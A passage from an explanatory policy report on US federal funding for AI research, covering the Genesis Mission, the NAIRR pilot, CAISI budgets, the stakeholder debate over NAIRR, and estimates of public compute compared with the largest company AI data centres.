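The largest of the new efforts is the Genesis Mission at the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and many of the country's fastest supercomputers. President Trump launched the mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that directs the department to connect its supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific datasets into one platform. The goal is to double the productivity of American research and speed up its impact within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission, and the White House science office coordinates the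 other agencies.

According to the House Science Committee, the department signed agreements with 24 companies, universities and philanthropies as partners in the mission in December 2025. In February 2026 it published 26 scientific challenges in energy, basic discovery and national security, and the next month it invited applications for funding. It also set up a consortium led by Argonne National Laboratory to build AI models for science, and a shared computing network called the American Science Cloud.

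Congress had provided some relevant money before the order. The budget law of July 2025 gave the Energy Department $150 million to clean and organise scientific data for AI, and gave the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, $115 million to speed up its missions with AI. In the summer of 2026 the department announced twelve larger "Phase II" project awards worth $159 million, according to the University of Washington, which received one. For 2027 the administration has requested $1.2 billion for the department's office for AI and quantum technology, APS News reports.

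Some reported totals are larger but harder to interpret. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports a federal pledge made in July, when Kratsios was telling Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. A White House science summit then produced $6 billion in "new initiatives", which include both company pledges and federal awards. Neither total is an appropriation, and some money may be counted in both.

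The mission would use AI to speed up science, so it differs from research on AI itself. But the two overlap, because building better models for chemistry or physics takes advances in AI methods. A stronger scientific model can also raise safety problems, for instance if it helps with dangerous biology. The mission's stated goal is productivity and does not include AI safety research.

NAIRR has also moved closer to the Genesis Mission. In the announcement Bruch wrote, Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the San Diego Supercomputer Center, described the new Operations Center as specifically aligned with the mission.

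### A senator's faster timetable

The American Science Acceleration Project has a similar aim and a much more ambitious deadline. It would build national AI infrastructure to make scientific advances ten times faster by 2030, according to Senator Martin Heinrich's office. Heinrich, a sponsor of the CREATE AI Act, launched the bipartisan proposal in May 2025 with a public request for ideas. The project has no budget of its own, and so far it matters in practice mainly because it shows that Democrats as well as the Trump administration want to use AI to accelerate science.

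### The AI institutes

NSF's National AI Research Institutes are older than any of these programmes. Congress wrote them into the same 2020 law that created the NAIRR Task Force. Each is a group of universities that works on a shared theme and typically receives up to $20 million over five years. NSF manages the competition, and other agencies and companies pay part of the cost. Unlike NAIRR, an institute pays salaries, so it can support a team of professors and doctoral students for years.

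The institutes' themes range from farming and education to the mathematics of machine learning. A few are closely related to AI safety. NSF and NIST jointly fund an institute for trustworthy AI in law and society, which the University of Maryland has led since 2023. In July 2025 NSF and its partners announced another $100 million for five institutes and a centre to connect them. One of the five, led by Brown University, studies how to make AI assistants trustworthy enough for people with mental health needs. The others work on materials, chemistry, education and the foundations of machine learning.

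### Money for safety research

NSF once ran a programme specifically for AI safety, called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It opened in 2023 with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and the partners planned to give out $20 million. The programme covered systems with parts that learn from data, such as self-driving cars or medical devices. Applicants had to explain how they would establish that the whole system was safe, including in conditions unlike those in its training.

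The programme also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on ordinary tasks. A project to build a more accurate image classifier, for example, would not have qualified just because fewer mistakes make a classifier safer in a sense. This unusually strict rule was meant to separate safety from capabilities when awarding funding, which neither NAIRR's broad focus areas nor the hubs' goals do.

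NSF made the first $10.9 million of awards in late 2023, and the second and last deadline for proposals was in January 2024. In 2024 the agency also gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, Northeastern University's facility for examining language models. Researchers can still propose safety projects to NSF's general computing programmes, but they compete for fewer grants against every other kind of computer science research.

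In July 2025 the AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead an additional research programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), methods for controlling AI systems, and robustness against attack. The plan did not specify an amount of funding. Congress funds DARPA by broad research category, so spending on such a programme is hard to identify in the federal budget.

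NSF's own accounts have the same limitation. The agency reports one total for AI, so a grant for interpretability and a grant for discovering new alloys with AI are counted together. Some awards since the plan do involve safety. One is for the institute at Brown, which NSF announced within a week of the plan and must have chosen earlier. Another is for the Operations Center, but that award cannot pay for research.

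### CAISI

The clearest example of federal funding for examining the risks of AI models is the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Roll Call reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal year 2026. By comparison, the 2025 budget law gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI.

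The administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for research on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and for publishing evaluations of them. The request would also fund 34 new AI positions at NIST.

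Safety is only part of the justification for this money. The request says the expansion will help secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance", and that the published evaluations should promote AI that protects "free speech and American values". Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack produces useful safety evidence whatever the reason for funding it. But the wording would also let the administration spend the increase on comparisons with Chinese models or on tests for political bias.

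The bill that would write CAISI into law authorizes less than the administration has requested. It authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsors both this bill and the CREATE AI Act, called the sum "insufficient" for all the duties the bill assigns. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's chair, supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill.

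The committee therefore argued about how much to increase the funding. A Republican sponsor proposed ten times the current appropriation, and the committee's Republican chair also wanted an increase. Republican appropriators voted to cut NSF's funding, however. This contrast suggests that members find it easier to support safety money when it pays for security testing by a government office.

The committee approved two smaller safety measures on the same day. One would have NIST run a voluntary programme to track flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and the other would have NSF support training for people who build trustworthy AI. Like the CAISI bill, both still need votes in the full House and Senate.

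### Requests, authorizations, appropriations and awards

The same dollar can appear in several categories of the table below, first as a request and later as an appropriation or an award. Amounts can also differ widely between categories. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2027, nearly five times what the administration requested.

| Kind | Programme | Amount | Is safety a stated purpose? |
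|---|---|---|---|
| Request | NSF, all AI work, 2027 | $655.2 million | Not broken out |
| Request | Energy Department, AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | Not broken out |
| Request | CAISI, 2027 | $27 million | Yes, mainly as security |
| Authorization, in force | NSF as a whole, 2027 | $18.9 billion | Not specific to AI |
| Authorization, not yet law | CAISI, 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Yes, mainly as security |
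| Authorization, not yet law | CREATE AI Act | No sum | In the House text only |
| Appropriation | NSF as a whole, 2026 | $8.75 billion | Not specific to AI |
| Appropriation | CAISI, 2026 | Up to $10 million | Yes, mainly as security |
| Appropriation | Energy Department, scientific data for AI, 2025 law | $150 million | No |
| Appropriation | National Nuclear Security Administration, AI, 2025 law | $115 million | No |
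| Award | NAIRR Operations Center, five years | $35 million | Yes, within one of NAIRR's four goals |
| Award | Genesis Mission, twelve Phase II projects | $159 million | No |
| Award | AI institutes, July 2025 round | $100 million, with partners | In one of the five institutes |
| Award | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round, 2023 | $10.9 million | Yes, the main purpose |
| Award, planned | Regional AI hubs, five years | About $100 million | No |

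## Why do people who disagree about AI risk support the same spending, and who objects?

The CREATE AI Act, which would write NAIRR into law, has supporters who agree on little else about AI. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists five endorsers of the first House version. Four are OpenAI, Google, IBM and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association. The fifth is the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from the kind of AI that OpenAI and Google build. Researchers who think companies exaggerate what AI can do have also supported NAIRR. The most detailed objection comes from two research institutes that expect the programme to strengthen the largest technology companies.

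### Groups worried about severe risk

The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) bases its case on incentives. Even the engineers who build advanced AI often can't explain how it reaches its decisions, and the Center considers research on explaining them ("explainability") essential to preventing serious harm. Without it, for example, it would be hard to guarantee that a military AI system won't misidentify a target, or to build good safeguards against people using AI to develop biological weapons. Companies can afford this research, but the Center argues that their incentives favour "shiny products". It says universities have "the right incentives" but lack the chips to do the research.

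The Center asked the Trump administration to fund NAIRR adequately and to make explainability research a priority. It also thought the programme was good value, since $30 million of federal money had come with donations worth more than $50 million.

The AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, endorsed the Senate bill in April 2026. Its director, Daniel Colson, said in the release from Sen. Todd Young's office that the bill would help fund "the alignment research needed to prevent the loss of control over AI systems". Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Colson also called independent evaluation of AI models a matter of national security. But the Senate text does not reserve any computing for safety, so these benefits would depend on how NSF allocates the computing.

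Anthropic, an AI company that also does safety research, argued for a much larger programme. It responded to both requests for advice on NAIRR from NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). In its response to their *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022), it wrote that progress in AI safety depends on broad public participation in research. It proposed a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, costing roughly $4 billion over three years. That is about $1.3 billion a year, more than three times what the NAIRR Task Force later proposed to spend on resources each year.

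Anthropic wanted most researchers to share this computing, but would have given around 30% of it to a few projects trying to build AI systems as large as the companies' own. In its response to OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021), it argued that academics who can replicate such systems can also "critique and analyze" them, and that the government could learn about progress in AI by watching which projects researchers wanted to run. This version of the safety case therefore involves training powerful models outside the companies. Anthropic suggested an extra review of the social effects of these large projects.

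Four others who wrote in 2022, including the Berkeley AI researcher Andrew Critch, worried more about what NAIRR's own users might do. They warned that larger models generally carry higher risks, and asked the programme to record how much computation each project uses, in FLOP, and to audit the largest ones.

### Universities

Universities would be the main users of NAIRR, so they have a direct interest in it. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) helped start the campaign for a national resource. In *We Must Pass the Create AI Act* (2023), it called on Congress to pass the bill, arguing mainly from access and progress. It expects that giving all colleges computing and data could "unleash a string of advancements in AI" and help the United States stay ahead of other countries.

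The institute also cares about safety. In its comments on the Task Force's interim report, Stanford HAI (2022) agreed that NAIRR should allocate some resources specifically to research on trustworthy AI. But it presents advances in AI as a reason for the programme. Someone worried about severe risk might see some of those advances as a drawback.

Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, found that no university in the world could build a frontier AI system on a par with industry's. They want governments to keep investing so that universities can train the next generation of researchers and do research in the public interest. Pamela Whitten, the president of Indiana University, endorsed the 2026 Senate bill because she thought wider access would speed up innovation.

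### Companies and trade associations

Congressional offices have published several lists of the bill's endorsers. *Booker, Heinrich, Young, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (Office of Senator Cory Booker, 2023) lists endorsers of the first Senate version, and *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, 2026) lists endorsers of the current House version.

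| Bill | Listed supporters |
|---|---|
| House, 2023 | Center for AI Policy, OpenAI, Google, IBM, ITI |
| Senate, 2023 | Microsoft, Anthropic, TechNet, ITI, SeedAI, NewMexico.AI, NSF, the National Security Commission on AI |
| Senate, 2026 | Indiana University, AI Policy Network, ITI, Cognizant, SeedAI, Business Software Alliance (BSA), TechNet |
| House, 2026 | IEEE-USA (an engineers' association), SeedAI, ITI |

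OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic are missing from the 2026 lists. Their absence is only weak evidence that they have lost interest, because ITI, BSA and TechNet represent large technology companies, and an office can leave supporters off its list.

The industry groups mostly expect NAIRR to spread the use of AI. BSA said in 2026 that NAIRR would increase adoption and help start-ups, small businesses and universities "put AI to work". ITI wants a hub where companies and the government can share computing and data. SeedAI, a non-profit that promotes wider access to AI, wants Congress to remove bottlenecks for everyone from students to "established businesses". However, the House bill's list of eligible users leaves out large companies.

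Some business supporters also mention safety. Microsoft said in 2023 that NAIRR would promote "AI innovation and risk mitigation", and TechNet spoke in 2026 of building "safe and trustworthy AI". SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, joined a letter in late 2024 that backed the bill because researchers need computing to analyse AI models and assess their risks. The Center for AI Policy makes a similar argument.

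Companies also have a commercial interest. They hire the students universities train, and some could sell computing to the programme. Others are more interested in data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported developing NAIRR and cited its own principle of opening up government data. The consulting firm Accenture told OSTP and NSF in 2021 that data should be the top priority, and warned them not to duplicate the computing that the national laboratories already offered.

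### Researchers who want to check companies' claims

Sayash Kapoor, Mihir Kshirsagar and Arvind Narayanan, then at Princeton, supported NAIRR in 2021 because they wanted researchers to expose "AI snake oil", their term for AI products that can't work as promised. One example was hiring software that claims to assess applicants' personalities from short videos. They wrote that such tools are usually no better than random number generators, yet companies were raising large sums to sell them.

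Kapoor and his colleagues also criticised scientists, because many studies that use machine learning report overoptimistic results that nobody can reproduce. Checking claims about a large language model takes a lot of computing, and researchers find it harder to get resources to check an old result than to produce a new one. Kapoor's group therefore asked NAIRR to support systematic reviews of published research and to set up benchmark datasets. Kapoor and Narayanan have since become prominent critics of predictions that AI will soon cause a catastrophe, but their 2021 proposal does not depend on that criticism.

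Other groups supported independent research for similar reasons. Consumer Reports (2021), which tests products for the public, applauded the plan for a shared resource. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2022) argued that research outside industry gives trustworthy evidence about safety, and cited a survey in which Americans expressed little trust in the leaders of technology companies. Cary, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted NAIRR to help people the market neglects, and recommended funding research on safety, security, privacy and equity whether or not it had commercial value.

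### The no-regret argument

These positions can be combined into an argument that NAIRR is a "no-regret" policy, meaning one that is worth its cost whether or not severe AI risks turn out to be real. Each group supplies part of it:

1. If AI is dangerous, independent researchers can help find the dangers and reduce them.
2. If AI is merely overhyped, independent researchers can show which claims are false.
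3. These researchers take years to train, so the government can't wait to find out how dangerous AI is.
4. The government should therefore fund them now.

The first premise is plausible, but it assumes that universities are independent and that computing is what they lack. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* says only that universities "often" put the public interest first, and it lists data and talent as well as computing among their needs. Professors also want publications and grants, and many take money from AI companies.

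Safety projects vary widely in how much computing they need. Anthropic cited an estimate from the Centre for the Governance of AI that a study of bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 required less than $100 of compute. Researchers could do much of that kind of work without NAIRR, as long as a company let them use the model. Examining the internal workings of a very large model takes far more hardware, so the case for NAIRR is much stronger for those projects.

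Some safety research depends more on human labor than on computing. Yonadav Shavit, Zachary Lipton, Samuel Bowman and two other researchers told the Task Force in 2022 that its plan left out a vital resource, the paid workers who rate an AI system's answers or show it how to behave. Companies already relied on this feedback to make their models behave more responsibly, but academics struggled to afford it. The group asked NAIRR to buy workers' time in bulk, as it would buy computing.

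The second premise holds even though AI has become far more capable since 2021. It is now hard to argue that AI in general is overhyped, but a particular product can still fail to do what its seller claims. Again, though, public computing may not help much. To test hiring software, a researcher mainly needs access to the product and records of how the people it assessed later performed. Kapoor and his colleagues cited evidence that simple rules, which can run on a laptop, predict social outcomes as well as AI does. Public computing would be more useful for testing companies' claims about large models.

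Training researchers is slow. An American doctorate in computer science typically takes five years or more, so a student who started when the pilot opened in January 2024 might finish in 2029. This is a good reason to start early if severe risks are decades away, but a weaker one for those who expect them soon, including the Center for AI Policy, which described superintelligence as "more imminent" in 2025. If they are right, NAIRR would mainly help by giving computing power to researchers who are already trained.

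Training people also takes money for salaries. NAIRR doesn't pay them, and NSF has been issuing fewer of the grants that do. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* points out that many smaller universities lack research scientists and technical staff, "a problem that can't be solved with more state-of-the-art GPUs".

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the money reaches people who study AI's risks or test claims about it. NAIRR also supports crop science, medicine and classroom teaching, which may be worth funding, but the no-regret argument doesn't cover them. The second is that the programme does no serious harm. If it sped up dangerous capabilities, for example, someone worried about severe risk could have good reason to regret supporting it.

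The supporters agree on the budget but not on how NSF should use it, so they would also judge the results differently. If NSF gave most of the computing to start-ups and applied science, BSA could reasonably call the programme a success, but the Center for AI Policy would have gained little of the explainability research it wanted.

### The objection from AI Now and Data & Society

Two research institutes that study the social effects of technology urged the Task Force to recommend against building shared research infrastructure at all. The AI Now Institute, then part of New York University, and Data & Society submitted a joint comment (2021), one of 84 responses to the government's first request for advice.

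Their main argument is that NAIRR would use public money to increase the power of a few companies, making them harder for governments to regulate. They hold that the AI advances of the 2010s came less from scientific breakthroughs than from huge amounts of computing and data, which these companies controlled. Research on that scale needs both the companies' machines and the software environments that run on them. No public institution could build an equivalent in the near future, they argue, so NAIRR would have to license the infrastructure from the same companies.

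NAIRR's advocates gave them some evidence for this. John Etchemendy of Stanford HAI had told *Science* that it would be "a huge mistake" to build a supercomputer centre, because commercial cloud companies would soon make it obsolete. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body that recommended the resource, also wanted to avoid the start-up costs of a government data centre. A former chief executive of Google led the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

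Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now who signed the comment, was blunter in FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, calling NAIRR "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". She argued that only the largest companies could pay the hundreds of engineers needed to maintain AI infrastructure, and that this is why even the CIA buys computing from Amazon. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* summarises an essay in which she compares these companies' influence on academic AI with the military's influence on American science during the Cold War.

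The second objection is that NAIRR defines "AI research" too narrowly. Legal scholars, anthropologists, historians and community groups have produced much of the evidence on how AI harms people, and most of them don't need a supercomputer. The American Psychological Association, which was willing to work with the Task Force, likewise told it that computer scientists need help from the social and behavioural sciences.

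AI Now and Data & Society asked "where else could hundreds of millions of dollars be better spent". They suggested that NSF could extend its AI research institutes to neglected subjects and stop companies from co-funding them. NSF could also pay for scholarships for under-represented students and for fellowships that place experts on technology and society in federal agencies. They also suggested public forums, held by NSF, where the communities that AI harms most would have a say in how AI is designed and used.

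The suggestions are reasonable, but cancelling NAIRR would not necessarily have paid for them. Its pilot has been fairly cheap, and the administration now wants to close NSF's social science directorate, so there is little reason to think it would spend the savings on anthropologists and historians.

The comment made three further objections:

- **Harm from large-scale AI.** Large models can discriminate against marginalised groups and use a lot of energy. The institutes wanted the public to debate whether it wants such systems before the government pays for more of them.
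- **Privacy.** NAIRR would give researchers government data, and a company could later reuse their models for purposes that no ethics reviewer had considered. The institutes wanted the project paused until someone solved these problems.
- **A "tech cold war".** Advocates described NAIRR as a way to beat China. The institutes warned that companies use such talk to resist regulation and antitrust cases.

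The pilot only partly addresses the privacy objection. NAIRR Secure offers special arrangements for confidential data, but projects must publish their results, so others can reuse open models however they like. The evidence for the warning about China is stronger. Republican sponsors cite competition first, and Jay Obernolte's broad AI bill would combine NAIRR with an override of state AI laws, though it would also add new federal rules for large developers.

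### Sarah Myers West's 2024 version

Sarah Myers West, another signatory and by then co-executive director of AI Now, made a narrower criticism after the pilot opened. In Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), she acknowledged that the pilot gave researchers access to government supercomputers and datasets, but said that many companies offered their models free with "some strings attached" about who could use them and for what research.

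She was more worried about the full programme. She expected it to consist mainly of contracts with cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some of the money would then pass to Nvidia for chips. She also questioned whether wider access was the right goal, since it might spread control to "just a slightly larger handful of companies". She would rather start from a social problem and ask whether AI is a good way to solve it.

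The AI Now Institute has since extended this criticism to AI investment in general, which it describes in *A Roadmap for Action* as "hoarding power for the few". Glickman, Kak and Myers West argue in an op-ed that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive.

### How well does the criticism fit the pilot?

The pilot is quite different from the system that AI Now and Data & Society predicted in 2021. Most of its computing comes from supercomputers that NSF funded and universities operate. The companies donated credits and services rather than charging the government a licence fee. The Center for AI Policy put the federal cost at $30 million and Marketplace put it at $140 million, both small compared with the $2.6 billion plan.

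But the pilot is too small to disprove the prediction. The institutes argued that the public sector could not independently match the resources behind large-scale AI research, and the pilot has never tried to. A programme as large as Anthropic wanted might well depend on the companies. In 2021, Anthropic advised the government against building a new "government cloud" and proposed a marketplace that would combine commercial cloud services with Energy Department supercomputers. NAIRR seems to face a trade-off, because the more computing it offers in the short term, the more of it would probably have to come from large companies.

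The share of the full programme's budget that would go to cloud companies is also unclear. Under the Task Force's plan, federal agencies would choose the providers, and university centres could compete with commercial ones. The plan therefore allows the outcome Myers West predicts but does not guarantee it.

The subsidy argument is fairly weak as a claim about money. Anthropic reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft together made over $124 billion in capital investments in 2021. The Task Force wanted to spend an average of $375 million a year on resources. Even if those companies had received all of it, the money would have equalled about 0.3% of their 2021 capital investments.

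The argument about dependence is stronger, because a small gift can matter a great deal to a university researcher. Universities also depend on companies for chips, and even one that owns its supercomputer can have little choice about who makes the processors. Publicly owned machines such as Delta run on Nvidia processors, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, estimates that Nvidia has 90% of the GPU market.

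Access to models is a more serious problem for safety research. Only the company that built a closed model can let outsiders study it, and donors to the pilot set their own terms. OpenAI's credits are mainly for safety and related research, but Anthropic offers Claude only for climate research, so a researcher looking for dangerous behaviour in Claude would not qualify. Donors can also stop giving, as with Nvidia's paused cloud service.

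A researcher who needs a company's model has to let that company see the proposal, which may discourage the critical studies that Kapoor and his colleagues wanted.

Maria Patterson, a data scientist, suggested a compromise in another 2021 comment. She wanted companies to provide extra capacity when public machines were full, but only services that researchers could replace with open-source software. She called reliance on paid services for essential parts an "outright bad idea". Her plan would limit dependence on cloud companies, but a researcher who wants to test a closed model can't use an open-source program instead.

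A more ambitious answer is for the government to build its own models. Brookings' *How public AI can strengthen democracy* calls the pilot "a good start" but proposes a federal agency that would operate AI models for the public, much as another agency runs public health insurance. Lockwood, discussing a similar proposal in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, argues that leading AI staff cost far more than taxpayers would consider affordable, and that "the public sector cannot stand on its own". If he is right, public models would reduce but not end the government's dependence on companies.

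### Cost, free markets and the speed of AI

The best-documented objection to NAIRR's cost comes from a supporter, CRA, which fears that NAIRR would draw money away from NSF's research grants. Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) describes private contributions as the bill's way of reducing the cost to the government, but they would increase the dependence that AI Now and Data & Society had warned about. Funding NAIRR mainly with public money would reduce that dependence but cost the government more.

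A free-market critic could argue that companies already have good reasons to fund useful research and that officials are bad at choosing which technology to buy. But people can doubt government planning without opposing public funding. Wallsten, Lam and Lovin (2025), in *TPI Comments on Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, warn the government against trying to "pick winners" but also hold that AI research needs both the public and private sectors. Safety research is one of the easier cases for public funding. If a university finds a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in models, every developer can use it, so no single company has much reason to pay the full cost.

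Some people object because they want AI to develop more slowly. Whittaker said in 2021 that the right move was to "pause on the rapid development of these technologies" while the public built better means of oversight. Her reasons were surveillance, biased systems and corporate power. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control could also object, because cheaper computing helps more people improve AI.

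The Center for AI Policy and the AI Policy Network share that fear and still supported the CREATE AI Act. The Center even counted it as a benefit that explainability research would help people build "more capable systems". Its position makes sense if the gain in safety outweighs the faster AI development, which depends on how much of the computing goes to safety research.

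## How much computing does it provide beside the AI companies?

The government-funded machines that the NAIRR pilot listed in January 2026 have about as much processing power as 2,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. The largest company data centre has the equivalent of about 1.1 million, roughly 550 times as much. Both numbers are estimates, and pilot projects get only part of the computing time on most of the machines.

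### The pilot's computing in 2024

The most detailed estimate comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in the pilot's first year. CSET added up the peak speeds, in 16-bit arithmetic, of the six computing resources the pilot started with. It got 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which it equated to about 5,000 H100s. That conversion fits a slower version of the chip. For the faster version, which peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, the total is closer to 3,800 chips.

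Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, accounted for 87.5% of this speed. Frontera in Texas supplied 4.5% and Delta in Illinois 4%.

To find out how much computing AI projects actually received, CSET took the hours awarded on each machine and multiplied them by the speed of the chips or servers involved. The result was about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing this by the combined speed shows how long the machines would need to do that much work:

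3.2 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP per second ≈ 850,000 seconds, or about 10 days

Together, the AI projects therefore received as much computing as all the machines could provide in ten days at full speed, less than 3% of a year's total. Many of the machines were already close to capacity with other scientific work.

In theory, the whole allocation was enough for one training run of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, but not of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. CSET calculated that training GPT-4 would take all the machines 64 days at full speed, or about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times the allocation.

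No single project could have had the whole allocation. Split evenly among 100 projects, it would give each 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, a little less than it takes to train a small model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

CSET acknowledged several weaknesses in the estimate, and most of them make the pilot look larger than it was:

- **Full use.** CSET assumed that every chip ran at its peak speed. At a more realistic 40%, the allocation falls to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, probably too little even for GPT-3.5.
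- **Memory.** CSET did not check whether each machine could hold the models in question.
- **Mixed hardware.** The total combines machines in different places, with different chips and networks, that could not have worked on one model together. Frontera, for instance, had more than 17,000 ordinary processors and only 360 GPUs.
- **Missing hours.** Projects had about 3.3 million hours on GPUs or servers, but CSET left out 750,000 of them because the pilot had not assigned them to a particular system. This makes the estimate too low.
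- **Company models.** Developers rarely disclose how much computing they use, so the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are outsiders' estimates.

### After Summit

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran Summit, planned to retire it on 15 November 2024 (ORNL, 2024). By CSET's figures, the other machines had a combined speed of about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP per second, equivalent to fewer than 500 H100s.

The pilot replaced Summit with newer chips at several university centres. Dahan and colleagues list 1,360 chips of the H100 generation: 608 on Vista in Texas, 456 on DeltaAI in Illinois, 136 on Expanse in San Diego, and 80 each on Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh and Anvil at Purdue. Frontier, Summit's much faster successor at Oak Ridge, does not appear on the pilot's January 2026 list.

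The list also has about 900 A100s, an older chip with roughly a third of the H100's speed, and more than a thousand slower GPUs. Adding these at their rated speeds brings the total to the equivalent of about 1,800 H100s. If the list doesn't yet include the 272 chips that NSF bought for the Illinois center, the total is about 2,100. A reasonable round figure is 2,000.

This is only about half the speed that CSET estimated for 2024, but the computing that AI projects can use has probably grown. Summit was fast, but AI projects could use it for only a small part of its running time. The newer machines suit AI better, and a larger share of some is set aside for the pilot. On Vista, for example, all researchers from outside the University of Texas system apply through NAIRR, according to the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). The pilot's 2.6 million A100-hours a year on the two Illinois machines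 alone provide about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed, nearly as much as the entire allocation CSET counted in 2024.

The pilot lost a single very large machine, Summit. Applicants for Summit had to need at least 20% of it, and that share was slightly faster on paper than all of Vista, now the largest machine on the list.

These figures exclude company donations, which in January 2026 still included cloud computing from Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park and time on Cerebras hardware. Most of these donations are hard to convert into FLOP, but Voltage Park's million GPU-hours are on H100s, according to the company's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. That is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed, which is more than the total CSET counted on the federal machines but equals only about 114 H100s running for a year.

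### Horizon

The largest increase could come from Horizon, TACC's new supercomputer. Its 4,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs were running in July 2026, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026), and the rest of the machine, built from ordinary processors, should be running by early 2027.

On Horizon's web page, TACC advertises a speed of 20 × 10^18 FLOP per second for AI in 16-bit arithmetic. This figure probably counts "sparsity", a feature that doubles a chip's rated speed by skipping some of the numbers in a calculation. Few developers use it for training. Without it, Horizon's speed is about 10 × 10^18 FLOP per second, equivalent to 10,000 H100s. That is about five times the speed of all the government machines on the pilot's list combined.

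It isn't clear how much of this computing will go to NAIRR projects. TACC's *NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility* says the facility that houses Horizon is "envisioned" as a key part of a future NAIRR. Dan Stanzione, who directs TACC, said in Bruch's announcement that the facility would provide computing "that NAIRR users will need". But Horizon was not on the pilot's list in January, and AI is only one of its uses. Teams from 11 scientific software projects, which model things like earthquakes, galaxies and viruses, helped TACC design it, and some of them will be among its first users. For now TACC accepts only large requests, though its *Horizon System Now Accepting Early Operation* promises smaller allocations later.

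### The largest company data centres

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It expresses their speed as an equivalent number of H100s, based on 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit, so the numbers are roughly comparable with those above.

The largest data centre that Epoch AI counted as operating was Meta's Prometheus, with the equivalent of 760,000 H100s in May 2026. Epoch AI projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million in July and that no data centre would be much larger than that until the second half of 2027.

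| Computing resource | Date | Approximate size in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot's initial machines | 2024 | 3,800 |
| The same without Summit | Late 2024 | 500 |
| Government machines on the pilot's list | January 2026 | 2,000 |
| Horizon, shared with all sciences | 2026 | 10,000 |
| Meta's Prometheus | May 2026 | 760,000 |
| SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 | July 2026, projected | 1.1 million |

Colossus 2 is therefore about 550 times the size of the pilot's government machines. Epoch AI expects its estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80% of the time. With that margin and a range of 1,800 to 2,100 for the pilot, the ratio is between 400 and 800. If Colossus 2 fell behind schedule and Prometheus is the better comparison, the ratio is about 380. These ratios understate the gap, because the pilot shares its machines with other users. Adding all of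 Horizon would reduce the ratio for Colossus 2 to about 90.

Electricity use provides a rough check. Horizon's data centre is designed for 15 to 20 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts for its computing hardware, some 50 to 60 times as much. Colossus 2 has about 110 times Horizon's AI speed, but a good part of Horizon's power will go to ordinary processors, so the two comparisons are fairly consistent.

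A large AI company also uses more than one site. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100s, based on the electrical capacity the company disclosed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains that such totals include the computing a company uses to answer its customers' questions, not just its research. Even if OpenAI used only a tenth of its computing for research and training, that would be 85 times the pilot's total.

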